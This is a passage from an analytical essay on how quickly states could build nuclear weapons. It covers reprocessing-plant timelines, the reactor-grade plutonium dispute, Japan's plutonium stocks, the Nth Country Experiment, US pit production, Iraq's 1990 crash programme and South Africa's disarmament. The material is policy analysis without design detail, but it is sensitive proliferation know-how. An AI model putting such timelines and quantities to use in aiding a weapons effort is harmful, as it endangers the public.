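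If this was right, spent fuel was not much of a barrier. A state could have the nuclear components of a weapon roughly four and a half to six and a half months after starting construction, including the week of operation and seven to ten days to make the parts.

In *Quick and Secret Construction of Plutonium Reprocessing Plants* (1978), GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed the claim and found that experts disagreed widely about how fast a plant could be built. It judged four to six months "not highly probable" but credible in some circumstances. It concluded, however, that many states without nuclear weapons had or could acquire the ability to build and run such a plant if they were not in a hurry.

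It was harder to judge whether the plant could be kept secret, partly because GAO had limited access to the relevant information. The US agencies involved thought that building and running the plant would carry a substantial risk of detection, though GAO pointed out that detection efforts had limits. GAO also thought the memorandum should make little difference to whether the United States allowed reprocessing of spent fuel, since US policy was mainly concerned with the spread of legitimate plants. Legitimate plants would give a country separated plutonium without a secret plant.

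A later study by Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, estimated that a small team would need about eight months of preparation before it could produce its first kilograms, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. This is longer than Oak Ridge's figure but much shorter than four years. Oak Ridge's estimate differs from that of Wohlstetter's team partly because it counts from the start of construction, which leaves out any earlier design work, purchasing and training. The Oak Ridge plant was also only a design, and a real one could have problems at startup.

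Newly discharged fuel from a power reactor normally has to cool for at least 180 days before reprocessing, which could add to the delay, but a state with decades of old fuel in storage would not have to wait.

For a country that has never built a weapon, even Oak Ridge's schedule might not shorten the total. If designing the weapon and making its non-nuclear parts takes a year, a plant that takes six months would be ready first. For a former nuclear power that had kept those parts, the reprocessing plant would account for nearly all of the breakout time, so the difference between six months and four years would matter a great deal.

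Inspectors check spent fuel once a year. That interval is longer than the IAEA's estimate of one to three months for a state with a reprocessing plant ready, and longer than Oak Ridge's estimate of the time needed to build one. The annual schedule is therefore safe only if the agency would notice the plant, as it assumes, or if the cameras and seals at the reactor alert it sooner.

### The dispute over reactor-grade plutonium

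All these estimates assume that plutonium from power reactors can be used in a weapon. Fuel usually stays in a power reactor for years, and the longer it stays, the more plutonium-240 and other unwanted isotopes build up alongside plutonium-239. Specialists call this mixture reactor-grade plutonium, to distinguish it from the weapon-grade plutonium that military programmes made by removing the fuel sooner.

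The US government holds that reactor-grade plutonium can be used in a weapon. According to the Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997), virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes will work, though some are less convenient and efficient. The department concluded that both unsophisticated countries and advanced nuclear powers could use reactor-grade material, and that its main drawback was that it would make weapons more complicated to design, make and handle.

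In 1977 the United States revealed that it had successfully tested a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962, and it released more details in 1994. The underground test in Nevada had a yield of less than 20 kilotons. Greg Jones, who also wrote one of the estimates for Iran, writes in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium…?* (2013) that the test ought to have settled whether such plutonium can be used in weapons but instead caused some of the fiercest controversy. The government released only a few facts about the test, and without an agreed figure for the plutonium-240 content, people can dispute how closely the material resembled what power reactors produce today. Jones's *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (2018) argues that such plutonium can make reliable weapons, which the test alone would not establish. Jones blames the contrary belief on a part of the nuclear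 industry that wanted to use plutonium as fuel.

The physicist Alexander DeVolpi disagrees, but he counts a material as usable in weapons only if a country can manufacture the weapon, test it in the field and produce it for its armed forces. By that stricter standard, lower-quality plutonium is "effectively demilitarized", since it has not been usable in military-quality weapons. He describes the dispute as largely one of definitions.

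The historical record supports DeVolpi less than it seems to, because the established nuclear powers had weapon-grade plutonium and so had no reason to build arsenals from anything worse. The record does show that they preferred weap​on-grade material. In the 1980s the United States considered spending billions of dollars on a plant to upgrade reactor-grade plutonium to weapon-grade, which it would hardly have considered if the difference were trivial.

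The Department of Energy's conclusion seems the safer assumption for a first device, because it came from a government that had access to the secret test results and no obvious interest in exaggerating the usefulness of other countries' material. The question is more open for an arsenal, because a former nuclear power's proven designs would probably have used weapon-grade material, and adapting them could lengthen N even though the plutonium was available at once.

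The IAEA's planning figure of 8 kg in effect matches the American position. The figure came from a 1967 UN document and originally referred to plutonium with more than 95 percent plutonium-239. The agency then applied it to all plutonium except material with at least 80 percent plutonium-238. Inspectors therefore count 8 kg of plutonium from a power reactor's fuel as one potential weapon.

### Japan's plutonium

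Japan is the clearest current case of a state without nuclear weapons that owns a large stock of separated plutonium. At the end of 2025 it owned about 44.4 tonnes, with 9.9 tonnes in Japan, 21.7 in the United Kingdom and 12.8 in France. Japanese power companies had sent spent fuel to both countries for reprocessing. At 8 kg per significant quantity, the total is about 5,550 significant quantities, but only about 1,240 of these are in Japan. The rest could contribute to a rapid breakout only if the British or French government allowed it to leave.

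| Separated plutonium in Japan, end of 2025 | Kilograms | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-oxide powder and similar material at reprocessing plants | 3,781 | 473 |
| Mixed-oxide powder and similar material at a fuel plant | 3,267 | 408 |
| Finished fuel at the fuel plant | 640 | 80 |
| Fresh fuel and research material at reactors and laboratories | 2,224 | 278 |

Nearly three-quarters of the domestic stock is therefore powder or similar material. Since most of it already contains uranium, the upper end of the IAEA's one-to-three-week range seems the better guide. Totals can hide changes that matter for breakout. Japan neither recovered nor used any plutonium in 2025, and the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expected the total to be unchanged in March 2026. But the stock inside Japan grew by 1.3 tonnes, about 160 significant quantities, because fresh fuel for the Takahama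 power station arrived from France.

Another 201 tonnes of plutonium, about 25,000 significant quantities, are in spent fuel. The IAEA's time standard of one to three months is for a state with a working reprocessing plant. Japan could not extract this plutonium quickly on an industrial scale. One of its two reprocessing plants, Tokai, is being dismantled and the other, Rokkasho, is still under construction, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Inventory and Inventory changes of Nuclear Material in Japan*.

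None of this is evidence that Japan wants a bomb. All its nuclear material is under inspection, and in June 2026 the IAEA again concluded that all of it had remained in peaceful use. Japan's Cabinet Office also publishes more detail about the stock than international guidelines require.

Japan's plutonium stock helps explain why outside observers estimated that Japan could rearm in six months to a year, while an internal Japanese study estimated three to five years. If Japan used this plutonium, M would be a few days and C about three weeks, so the non-nuclear work, N, would determine the total time. The outside estimate is therefore a guess at N, and its upper end matches the one year that Wohlstetter's team estimated for countries that already had fissile material.

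The Japanese study's end point, a missile warhead, was more demanding, but the study also allowed time for a breeder reactor and a larger reprocessing plant. A country with 1,240 significant quantities at home would hardly need either to get enough plutonium for a prototype. The study most likely included them as a way to get better plutonium, because isotopes that sustain the chain reaction make up only 67 percent of Japan's domestic stock. An official who agreed with DeVolpi would largely disregard that stock and estimate that a weapon would take years, while one who agreed with the Department of Energy would count it and estimate months.

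A former nuclear power could be much closer to a weapon than Japan is. At the end of 2024 the United Kingdom held 141 tonnes of separated civilian plutonium, France 114, Russia 66 and the United States 49, including some that belonged to foreign customers. China did not report a figure. The four stocks total about 46,000 significant quantities. The IAEA's assumptions about ready workshops, rehearsed staff and finished non-nuclear parts are far-fetched for Japan but would be nearly accurate for any of these four states in the first years after disarmament, unless it had destroyed the workshops and parts along with the warheads.

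## Experiments and experience on the time from material to warhead

Once a state has fissile material, the non-nuclear work (N in the formula) usually determines how soon it could have a weapon. A former nuclear power should finish that work much faster than a newcomer. Nobody knows how much faster, since no state has dismantled its arsenal and then rebuilt it. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from the United States, which once measured how long beginners took to design a bomb and has spent decades trying to restart production lines it closed.

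### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 Livermore, an American nuclear weapons design laboratory, asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, to design a nuclear bomb without using secret information. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment because officials were wondering how many more countries, up to some unknown "Nth", could build the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified US records, has collected what the government has released about the project.

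The design had to be credible and powerful enough to matter militarily, so that even a few weapons would affect a small country's foreign relations. The physicists could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified computing help. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no committee member's reaction could give them a clue.

The laboratory expected the project to take a year, but it took three. The team had a first complete design by the end of 1965, a final draft report in December 1966 and a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Because the participants worked part-time, the project took about three person-years of work. After their last briefing at Livermore, the veteran weapons designer James Frank told them that the device would have worked, with a yield of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb's. It was too big for a missile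 but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck. A State Department notice also called the design workable. Outsiders cannot check these assessments because the Department of Energy still withholds most of the report, including its main conclusions.

A government in a hurry could probably produce a design in less than three years, because it could assign more people and have them work full-time. The physicists also chose the harder of two basic types of weapon, partly because they found it a more appealing problem, and they acknowledged that they could have finished the other much sooner. Two reviewers commented that a real government might care more about quick results. But Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

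However, three years could easily be too short an estimate of the time to a finished weapon, because the team never built anything and the experiment timed only the design part of N. The team assumed that their imaginary country had workshops and factories able to make five to ten weapons a year. The plants to supply the plutonium would have needed several hundred workers. A workshop also has to learn to make each part to the required standard, and a paper exercise leaves out the failed attempts.

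A former nuclear power could skip most of that stage because it already has designs that worked in tests. This advantage may be greater than the three years suggest, because some weapons may be too hard to design without testing. The team thought their simple design was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, the much more powerful type in modern arsenals, without testing it.

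### Skill that nobody wrote down

In briefings after the experiment, Frank said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that most technical people would find knowledge and understanding much harder to transfer. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, developed this idea into an argument about disarmament. They reasoned that the physics in textbooks will survive, but that making weapons also takes tacit knowledge, which exists only in the people who have it. If design work stops and the designers retire or die without training successors, that knowledge is lost. A state that later wanted weapons would have to relearn it by trial and error, in a process more like inventing the bomb than copying it. They concluded that the world could, in this qualified sense, "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

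The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises the two researchers' historical evidence. Manhattan Project physicists first thought that turning fissile material into a bomb would be the easy part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because its task would be too simple, but the laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design, but Soviet scientists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, but Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project and ended up with a significantly different bomb.

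These durations are a weaker measure of skill than they appear to be. The Soviet Union also had to produce its plutonium during those four years, in a country devastated by war, and obtaining the material may have taken most of that time. A former nuclear power with tonnes of separated civilian plutonium would not face that delay.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore are more direct evidence. By then the designers used computer programs of up to a million lines on the world's most powerful machines, but they insisted that the programs did not remove the need for human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling fast as people retired or left. This suggests that a country could lose most of its design skill within one working lifetime. But experts have a reason to think they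 are hard to replace, and these experts worked on advanced warheads. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nothing in their research rules out a crude device, made reasonably quickly by people willing to take short cuts.

Critics can reply that a later programme knows that a bomb can work and has far better computers than the Manhattan Project had. The Livermore team listed that knowledge among its own advantages, along with the literature published since 1945. Knowing that a bomb can work cannot be decisive, since Soviet and British scientists knew it too and were still slower than the Americans. Published research and computing power are more serious objections. Three beginners with 1960s computers needed less than two years to produce a first complete design, and almost any government can now buy far more computing power.

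Computers help much more with design than with manufacture, however, and even in design they have limits. *Responsive Infrastructure* (Scheber 2025), a study of the American weapons complex, argues that new designers need experiments to learn where the simulations go wrong, and quotes an experienced designer as saying, "The codes always lie." One experienced designer recommended about twelve large non-nuclear experiments a year. The United States carried out four in fiscal year 2013 and seven in 2014, and its main facility for them carried out four in 2023.

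American readiness to test a weapon has also declined since the last US nuclear test in 1992. The government now requires its Nevada site to be able to carry out a test with limited instruments within 36 months. John Hopkins, a former head of nuclear testing at Los Alamos, argued in 2017 that the necessary knowledge was "all but gone" and that the country would have to reinvent the process. Los Alamos director Siegfried Hecker was more optimistic in 1997, saying that other experiments in Nevada kept most of the key skills in use.

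Scheber wants a larger weapons complex and so has reason to stress the current one's weaknesses. But the United States never disarmed, and it gave priority to maintaining its laboratories even while its factories aged. If it has still lost skills, a state that kept a small staff of experts as a hedge after disarmament could expect to lose some too.

### Restarting American pit production

The best-documented attempt to rebuild part of a weapons complex is the American effort to restore production of pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. At the height of the Cold War, the United States made between 1,000 and 2,000 pits a year. Its factory at Rocky Flats in Colorado closed abruptly in 1989 after an FBI raid (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026, *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*).

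Moving production to Los Alamos was harder than expected, even though the site already had a working plutonium facility. One type of machine brought from Rocky Flats no longer produced acceptable parts, despite doing the same job with some of the same operators. Engineers eventually traced the fault to the difference in altitude between the two sites, which no manual could have covered because nobody had known that altitude mattered.

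Los Alamos made 31 plutonium pits between 2007 and 2011, starting eighteen years after Rocky Flats closed. At its peak, Rocky Flats made that many in six to eleven days. In 2011, Los Alamos staff mishandled plutonium while arranging it for a photograph, and the plutonium facility there shut down for several years. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons complex, abandoned four plans for pit factories in two decades, according to Physics Today's *Despite unknowns, NNSA plunges ahead on plutonium pits* (2023).

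Under the current plan, adopted in 2018, Los Alamos would make 30 pits a year and a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina would make 50. Los Alamos produced its first pit certified for the stockpile under this effort in 2024. In April 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told Congress that the laboratory had "just begun" production, according to Salem's *EnergySec* (2026). The law required at least 10 pits in fiscal year 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. Current output is secret, and an NNSA spokesman, citing classification, declined to tell The Washington Times (2025) whether the agency had met the requirement.

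The target dates have moved repeatedly. In 2015 the NNSA planned to be able to make 50 to 80 pits a year at Los Alamos by 2023. In 2019 it aimed for 30 a year there by 2026, a date later pushed back to 2028. Congress wanted a total of 80 a year by 2030, but by 2025 the NNSA did not expect to reach that rate until about 2035. In February 2026 a senior NNSA official set a new goal of at least 60 a year at Los Alamos by the end of 2028, as Liang (2026) reported in *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*. Wright hopes for 80 a year as soon as 2030, with Los Alamos still the only plant.

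Savannah River will take longer. The NNSA expects to complete it between late 2031 and mid-2035, according to Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, and some of its employees doubt it will meet even that schedule. The latest official cost of the main building is $23.5 billion (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building*, 2026). Workers there will also need training, and in March 2026 the NNSA (2026) approved construction of a centre where operators can practise on the same kinds of equipment with substitute materials.

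Other American production lines have had similar gaps.

| US capability | Stopped | Restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium pits | 1989 | 31 made in 2007–2011; production "just begun" again in April 2026 |
| Tritium, a short-lived form of hydrogen used in modern warheads | Late 1980s | First new batch in 2005 |
| A specialised alloy | About 2006 | Approved for production in November 2026 |
| Nuclear test explosions | 1992 | Not restarted; 36 months' preparation allowed |

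The gaps were long partly because the United States could wait. Retired warheads supplied plenty of tritium in the 1990s. The government did not choose a new way to make it until late 1998, and the restart took about seven years from that decision, even though it used an existing power reactor. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) describes two decades of reliance on alloy made earlier. The time from closure to restart is therefore a poor measure of how long the rebuilding took.

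### Why an emergency programme would be faster

The United States had no urgent need for pits either. In 2006 the JASON group, a panel of scientists that advises the government, concluded that most types of pit would last at least a century. In 2026 it again found that the plutonium was ageing slowly, and it had so far seen no effect that raised doubts about the weapons' performance.

Much of the delay comes from legal, political and contracting problems rather than lost skill. In September 2024 a judge ruled that the NNSA had not adequately studied the environmental effects of its two-site plan. The agency had to write a new study and hold hearings on five dates in May 2026, according to *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings* (Liang, 2026). A senior Republican senator asked whether the country needed two plants, and another objected when officials moved $149 million from Savannah River to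 Los Alamos. The NNSA, unhappy with the contractor running the Savannah River site, also put that contract out to tender.

Similar problems affect the rest of the weapons complex. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) counts a combined delay of 30 years across the major projects under construction, up from 9 years in 2023. It attributes delays and extra costs mainly to poor management by contractors, poor work by suppliers and rising prices. A government that feared for its survival could suspend environmental reviews, pay whatever suppliers asked and give the programme priority for skilled staff.

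A state rebuilding in an emergency could also accept a lower standard and might settle for a few weapons that are less reliable. The NNSA wants to make dozens of pits a year for decades, each certified for use in an existing type of warhead, in plants that meet modern safety rules. There are already signs that American production can move faster under pressure. David Beck, the official who set the new target for Los Alamos, told senators that projections for 2026 had risen after he consulted experts and changed the "regulatory environment" there. The laboratory's director said in March 2026 that it was ahead of schedule to make 30 pits a year by 2028. Both men have an interest in reporting progress, and their statements are hard to check because output is secret.

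Even in an emergency, a rearming state would probably need gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle radioactive material, and Los Alamos has had trouble obtaining them. The state would also have to train new operators. Spaulding and Asplund warn that rushing production endangers workers. A country with only one plant can also lose years of output after a safety lapse, as the shutdown after 2011 showed.

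Although peacetime procedures have slowed the United States, it has advantages that a long-disarmed state would lack. It still has its design laboratories, a working plutonium facility and thousands of finished pits. It also kept some old factories open, including a 1945 building at the Y-12 site in Tennessee that still processes uranium for warheads. When the government needed replacement warhead parts in the 1990s, the plant was running and could help make them. A state that closed such a plant under a disarmament treaty would have to start again with new equipment and staff.

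The time needed to build an arsenal depends on the production rate as well as on how long it takes to make the first successful part. The hundred weapons at the top of Fetter and Oelrich's range would take 20 months at 60 pits a year and 40 months at 30. The imaginary factories in the Nth Country Experiment, making five to ten weapons a year, would need 10 to 20 years.

### The dispute over Iran's weaponisation time

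In January 2025, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* argued that Iran could build a bomb within three to five weeks of obtaining enough weapons-grade uranium. It based this estimate on China, which assembled its first weapon within weeks of having the uranium. Two days later, *Response to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on Iran’s short timeline* (Albright and Burkhard, 2025), written for the Institute for Science and International Security, estimated that Iran would need about six months.

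The article counted from when Iran had the uranium, while the institute counted from the decision to build a weapon. Albright and Burkhard objected that the article had failed to mention a critical assumption, that all of Iran's other components would already be finished. Iran would then need only to turn the uranium into metal parts and assemble the weapon. In the formula, N would be complete and only C and A would remain. Three to five weeks is plausible for those two steps, since the IAEA allows one to three weeks for the first. China's short final stage also came after years of work on everything else.

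The institute also considered a worst case in which Iran worked in secret for four months before making any weapons-grade uranium. Albright and Burkhard thought Iran would still need at least six to ten weeks once it had the uranium, at least twice as long as the article had claimed. The total is then about six months. When both estimates are counted from when Iran has the uranium, the gap between them shrinks from a factor of five or more to a factor of about two.

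The remaining gap reflects how similar they thought Iran was to China. Albright and Burkhard pointed out that China had extensive Russian help and could develop, test and produce its weapon without interruption. Iran had stopped its main weapons programme in 2003 with some work unfinished, and had to expect sabotage or air strikes. The estimates also depend on the end point. Both Iranian figures are for a first weapon, and the institute's is for a crude device that a missile could not carry. Albright (2024), in *How quickly could Iran make nuclear weapons today?*, reports that most assessments allow a few years for a production line of missile warheads.

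The article also argued that Iran could finish a weapon in secret, even under threat of attack. Albright and Burkhard replied that Iran risked detection soon after deciding to build one and at every later stage. A year earlier, however, Albright had written that Western intelligence might miss the start of the work. Iran could then wait until the fourth month to divert uranium from inspected sites, leaving other governments less than two months to respond. If that is right, the response window is much closer to the article's figure than to the institute's six months.

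The article's assumption fits a newly disarmed nuclear power better than it fitted Iran, if the state kept its non-nuclear parts. If a treaty required it to destroy them, six months is a better estimate, as long as the workshops and experienced staff remain. Decades later, new staff would have the records but would have to rediscover whatever the records left out, as the engineers at Los Alamos did with the machines from Rocky Flats.

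## Past crash programmes, a past disarmament and cross-national data

The six-month estimate for Iran is for a crash programme that Iran had not begun. Iraq began one in August 1990, using fuel from civilian research reactors under IAEA inspection, and bombing stopped it five months later. This is the closest known case to a breakout from civilian material. South Africa is the nearest precedent for disarmament, as the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. With only two such cases, researchers have also compared nuclear programmes across many countries and simulated programmes that never happened.

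### Iraq's dash for one bomb

Iraq decided in 1988 to build nuclear weapons and planned to have the first by the summer of 1991. It meant to use uranium from its own secret enrichment plants, but these were still far from producing enriched uranium when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. According to Albright's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997), the government ordered its scientists in the middle of that month to use reactor fuel instead. General Hussein Kamel, the minister in charge, wanted a nuclear device within six months, by the end of February 1991. The Los Angeles Times (1995) and the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* give the target as April. *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* adds that Iraq planned to wait until after a routine inspection in November and then present the world with a finished bomb.

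The fuel, supplied by France and Russia, contained 39.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in 175 fuel elements. At an average enrichment of 84 percent, that is about 33 kg of uranium-235, or 1.3 significant quantities. Only about 11 kg of the uranium-235 was in fresh fuel. The rest had been inside a reactor, and much of it was highly radioactive and hard to process. Iraq later said it had intended to make only one weapon from this stock. Albright finds this credible because Iraq would have lost a good deal of the uranium while making the weapon.

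Iraqi engineers installed the equipment for recovering the uranium in an existing shielded building at the Tuwaitha research centre. They had just finished testing it, and had not yet recovered any uranium, when the bombing began on 17 January 1991 and destroyed it. They had planned to process one fuel element a day, which would have taken 175 days, until the second week of July, more than four months past Kamel's deadline. One inspector thought they could have sped up part of the work. The IAEA's conversion time for irradiated fuel is at most three months, about half of what Iraq planned for this step alone, so the estimate errs on the safe side for an inspectorate.

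Iraq also wanted to enrich some of the uranium further, in a small plant with 50 centrifuges. As of December 1990, the plan was for the plant to receive its first uranium in July 1991 and finish between October 1991 and January 1992. But Iraq lacked many of the parts, and the embargo after the invasion kept it from buying them. Iraq was considering a weapon that would not need the further enrichment.

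Albright and the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) give several dates by which Iraq might have finished a nuclear weapon.

| Source of the date | End point | Date | Months after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamel's order | One device | End of February 1991 | 6 |
| Several inspectors | One device | Middle to end of 1991 | 10–16 |
| IAEA | Uranium for one low-yield device | End of 1991 | 16 |
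| Iraqi scientists | One assembled device | Not before the end of 1992 | 28 |

The inspectors' dates assume that Iraq would have solved its remaining technical problems, and Albright calls the dates highly uncertain. The Iraqi scientists had a reason to give a late date, since they were trying to persuade inspectors that the programme had been less advanced than it looked. The IAEA noticed that Iraqi officials tended to misrepresent their experts' competence, and it had not yet checked this estimate. A year to a year and a half from the order seems a fair estimate, with some chance that the project would have failed altogether.

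The Federation of American Scientists' *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* reports a much longer estimate. Weapon designers from the United States, Britain, France and Russia met in April 1992 and concluded that Iraq might have needed at least three more years. They assumed that Iraq would have continued its original programme, and they met three years before it admitted to the crash programme. Other experts thought a crash programme using the reactor fuel could have taken 6 to 24 months. These estimates are compatible because they describe different routes to the bomb.

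They also suggest that the civilian fuel would have saved Iraq between one and about four years. The IAEA thought that a device made with Iraq's own enriched uranium would not have been ready before late 1992, and Albright projected that Iraq would not have had enough of its own material until 1995.

Using the reactor fuel did not speed up the non-nuclear work. Iraq had been working on the weapon itself since at least 1988, and according to Albright that work was about a year behind schedule. An Iraq that had started from nothing in August 1990 would have needed far longer than the table suggests. Some inspectors suspected that Iraq had always planned to use the reactor fuel. The IAEA doubted this because Iraq had started work too late to have a missile that could carry a weapon in 1991.

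### Nobody noticed

The IAEA inspected the fuel in November 1990, three months after Kamel's order, and found no breach of the rules, according to the London Review of Books (1991). The finding was correct, because all the fuel was still there. That month the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Program* (1990) reported general agreement that Iraq could develop a sizeable nuclear capability within the next decade, though it also considered what a bomb within a few months would mean for the crisis. Albright points out that the bombing then ended the crash programme without the United States and its allies knowing it. They learned of it only in August 1995, when Kamel defected and Iraq handed over hidden documents.

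After the war, inspectors found all the fuel and removed it from Iraq. The IAEA's director general told the UN Security Council that Iraq had left the fuel intact because bombing had destroyed the equipment for processing it, not out of respect for its legal commitments.

An inspection after January 1991 would probably have revealed a diversion, as would a refusal to let inspectors in. If Iraq had started processing on 17 January and inspectors had returned within three months, the IAEA's goal for irradiated fuel, other governments would have learned of the diversion in mid-April, with about half the fuel still to process. They would then have had perhaps three months to respond, plus the time Iraq needed to finish the weapon. But eight months would already have passed since Iraq's decision.

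Estimates for Iraq also indicate how long a state would need to restart a programme that others had dismantled. By 1993 Iraq had lost its enrichment plants and reactor fuel, but the CIA believed it still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. The agency estimated that if sanctions and inspections ended, Iraq could produce enough material for one bomb in five to seven years. According to Albright, Iraq could have a weapon in less than a year if it used material smuggled from abroad, and within a few weeks if it had already made the rest of the weapon.

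### South Africa's disarmament

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk did not disclose that they had existed until March 1993. Inspectors had no weapons to count, so they checked the enrichment plant's operating records to see whether the uranium it had made matched what South Africa declared, and they visited the former weapons sites.

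South Africa kept a research reactor, a nuclear power station and its highly enriched uranium. If all of the 450 to 600 kg still under inspection in 2002 was enriched to 90 percent, it came to between 16 and 22 significant quantities, about three times the number of weapons the country had given up. Disarmament therefore had almost no effect on M, the time to obtain the material, but it lengthened the rest of the work by removing finished weapons and breaking up the organisation that made them.

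Sagan lists South Africa among the nine countries that Wohlstetter's team estimated in 1977 would need one year to build a weapon. South Africa had not yet finished one. By the early 1990s it had built six and its specialists were still available, so a few months to a year is a reasonable guess for how long it would have needed to rebuild a first weapon. In 2002 it still had the uranium, but many of the specialists had probably moved on, and a year might have been too short.

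A disarmed great power would differ from South Africa first in scale. Fetter and Oelrich's 5 percent margin of error amounts to at most 30 kg of South Africa's stock, enough for roughly one weapon. For Russia, it would be enough for about 3,000 weapons. The IAEA conceded in its work on Iraq that some uncertainty is inevitable when inspectors try to prove that a whole country has no easily hidden objects. That uncertainty grows with the size of the country and its programme.

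South Africa also had no nuclear-armed rival whose disarmament it had to trust, and it gave up its weapons as its regional wars and apartheid government were coming to an end. It has never tried to rebuild, despite holding enough material for a new arsenal, but a government that feared its neighbours were secretly rearming might behave quite differently.

### Scoring countries' capacity

Political scientists who study nuclear latency have mostly counted the resources a country has for building weapons. In 1984 Stephen Meyer listed what a country would need for a weapons programme, including metallurgists, electricity and nuclear engineers. He could not count some of these directly, so he used substitutes. He assumed that a country had nuclear engineers if it had run a research reactor for three years, and that it had specialists in electronics and explosives if it assembled cars and made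 radios or televisions. By this method, 34 countries could build nuclear weapons in 1982. Richard Stoll's update raised the number to 48 for 1992, partly by assuming that any country could buy uranium on the world market.

In 2007 Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke reduced the list to seven ingredients and scored each country from zero to seven. Sagan found that Trinidad and Tobago had a higher score in 2001 than North Korea, which tested a nuclear weapon five years later. He also found that Egypt scored higher than South Africa. South Africa fell short of the full score because it supposedly lacked chemical engineers and chemical plants, even though it had already built six weapons and still had the uranium.

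The score adds up its ingredients, so a country with no uranium can make up the points by assembling cars. But a country that cannot get fissile material cannot build a bomb, however much industry it has. Sagan argues that such scores have greatly exaggerated the number of countries close to a bomb and have led some scholars to conclude, wrongly, that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had failed.

*Almost Nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) avoids that problem by counting enrichment and reprocessing facilities, the plants that matter most. Its dataset has 253 entries covering every known facility of either kind built between 1939 and 2012, from laboratories to large plants. It records each facility's type and size and marks doubtful cases. The size column is essential because a simple count of entries would treat a laboratory as equal to a commercial plant. The first entry, for example, is an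 Algerian laboratory with shielded chambers for handling radioactive material, which the dataset classes as a small reprocessing facility.

This is an improvement, but such a list cannot give a breakout time because it leaves out stocks of material. South Africa could have rearmed from its stock with no enrichment plant running. The dataset is also limited to facilities that outsiders have found, so in 1990 it would have missed most of Iraq's enrichment programme.

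### Averages and selection bias

Sagan reviews a 2005 study by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, that measured how long past programmes took with each method of making fissile material. The study covered failed and abandoned programmes as well as successful ones.

| Technology | Countries interested | Countries that succeeded | Average years to significant production |
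|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge enrichment | 18 | 7 | 14 |
| Electromagnetic enrichment | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Reprocessing | 19 | 13 | 10 |

The ten-year average for reprocessing is far longer than either Oak Ridge or Wohlstetter's team estimated. Iraq had a small plant of a similar kind ready to run in five months, though it never learned how well the plant worked. Most of the countries in the average were not in a hurry. Many wanted reprocessing for civilian fuel, or wanted to keep open the option of a bomb without committing to one, so they had no reason to spend heavily to save a few years.

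The electromagnetic row also shows that the technology alone does not determine how long a programme takes. The one success was the American wartime programme, which had almost unlimited money and took about three years. Iraq chose the same method in late 1981, using technology that the United States had since declassified, and after nine years had made virtually no highly enriched uranium.

This is selection bias, because the programmes researchers can observe are not a fair sample of the ones they want to know about. Suppose that ten countries could each build a plant in two years if they hurried. Two of them hurry and the other eight take six years. The average is 5.2 years, more than twice as long as any of them would need in an emergency. An analyst who used this average as a breakout time would underestimate how fast a country could build a plant.

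The averages can also be biased the other way, because they cover only programmes that succeeded, and eleven of the eighteen countries interested in centrifuges did not succeed. Some of these stopped by choice, but others may have lacked the skill, and leaving them out makes the technology look easier than it is for a typical country. The fastest times may also be missing from the record, because some countries with advanced nuclear industries, such as Japan and Germany, have never raced for a bomb.

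The first kind of bias probably matters more for a former great power, because it would have the skill and, if it were rearming in a crisis, strong reason to hurry. Historical averages would then greatly overestimate the time it would need.

Selection also affects research on motives. Mattiacci and Jones found that countries with nuclear latency are more likely to pursue and acquire nuclear weapons. Governments that have the technology may be tempted to use it. But some governments acquire the technology because they already want a bomb, and it is hard to separate these two explanations with statistics alone. Only the first would imply that closing civilian plants reduces a disarmed state's desire to rearm.

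### Simulating a weapons programme

Simulations break the work into tasks instead of relying on averages for whole programmes. *Nuclear Weapons Latency* (Sweeney 2014) describes the best-known tool of this kind, a stochastic Petri net from David Sweeney and William Charlton at Texas A&M University. A Petri net is a diagram of tasks and the conditions each one needs before it can start. Finishing one task creates the conditions for others. In the stochastic version, a computer runs the network many times, drawing each task's duration at random from a range, and records when each run produces a weapon that an ordinary aircraft or missile could deliver. The result is a distribution of completion times.

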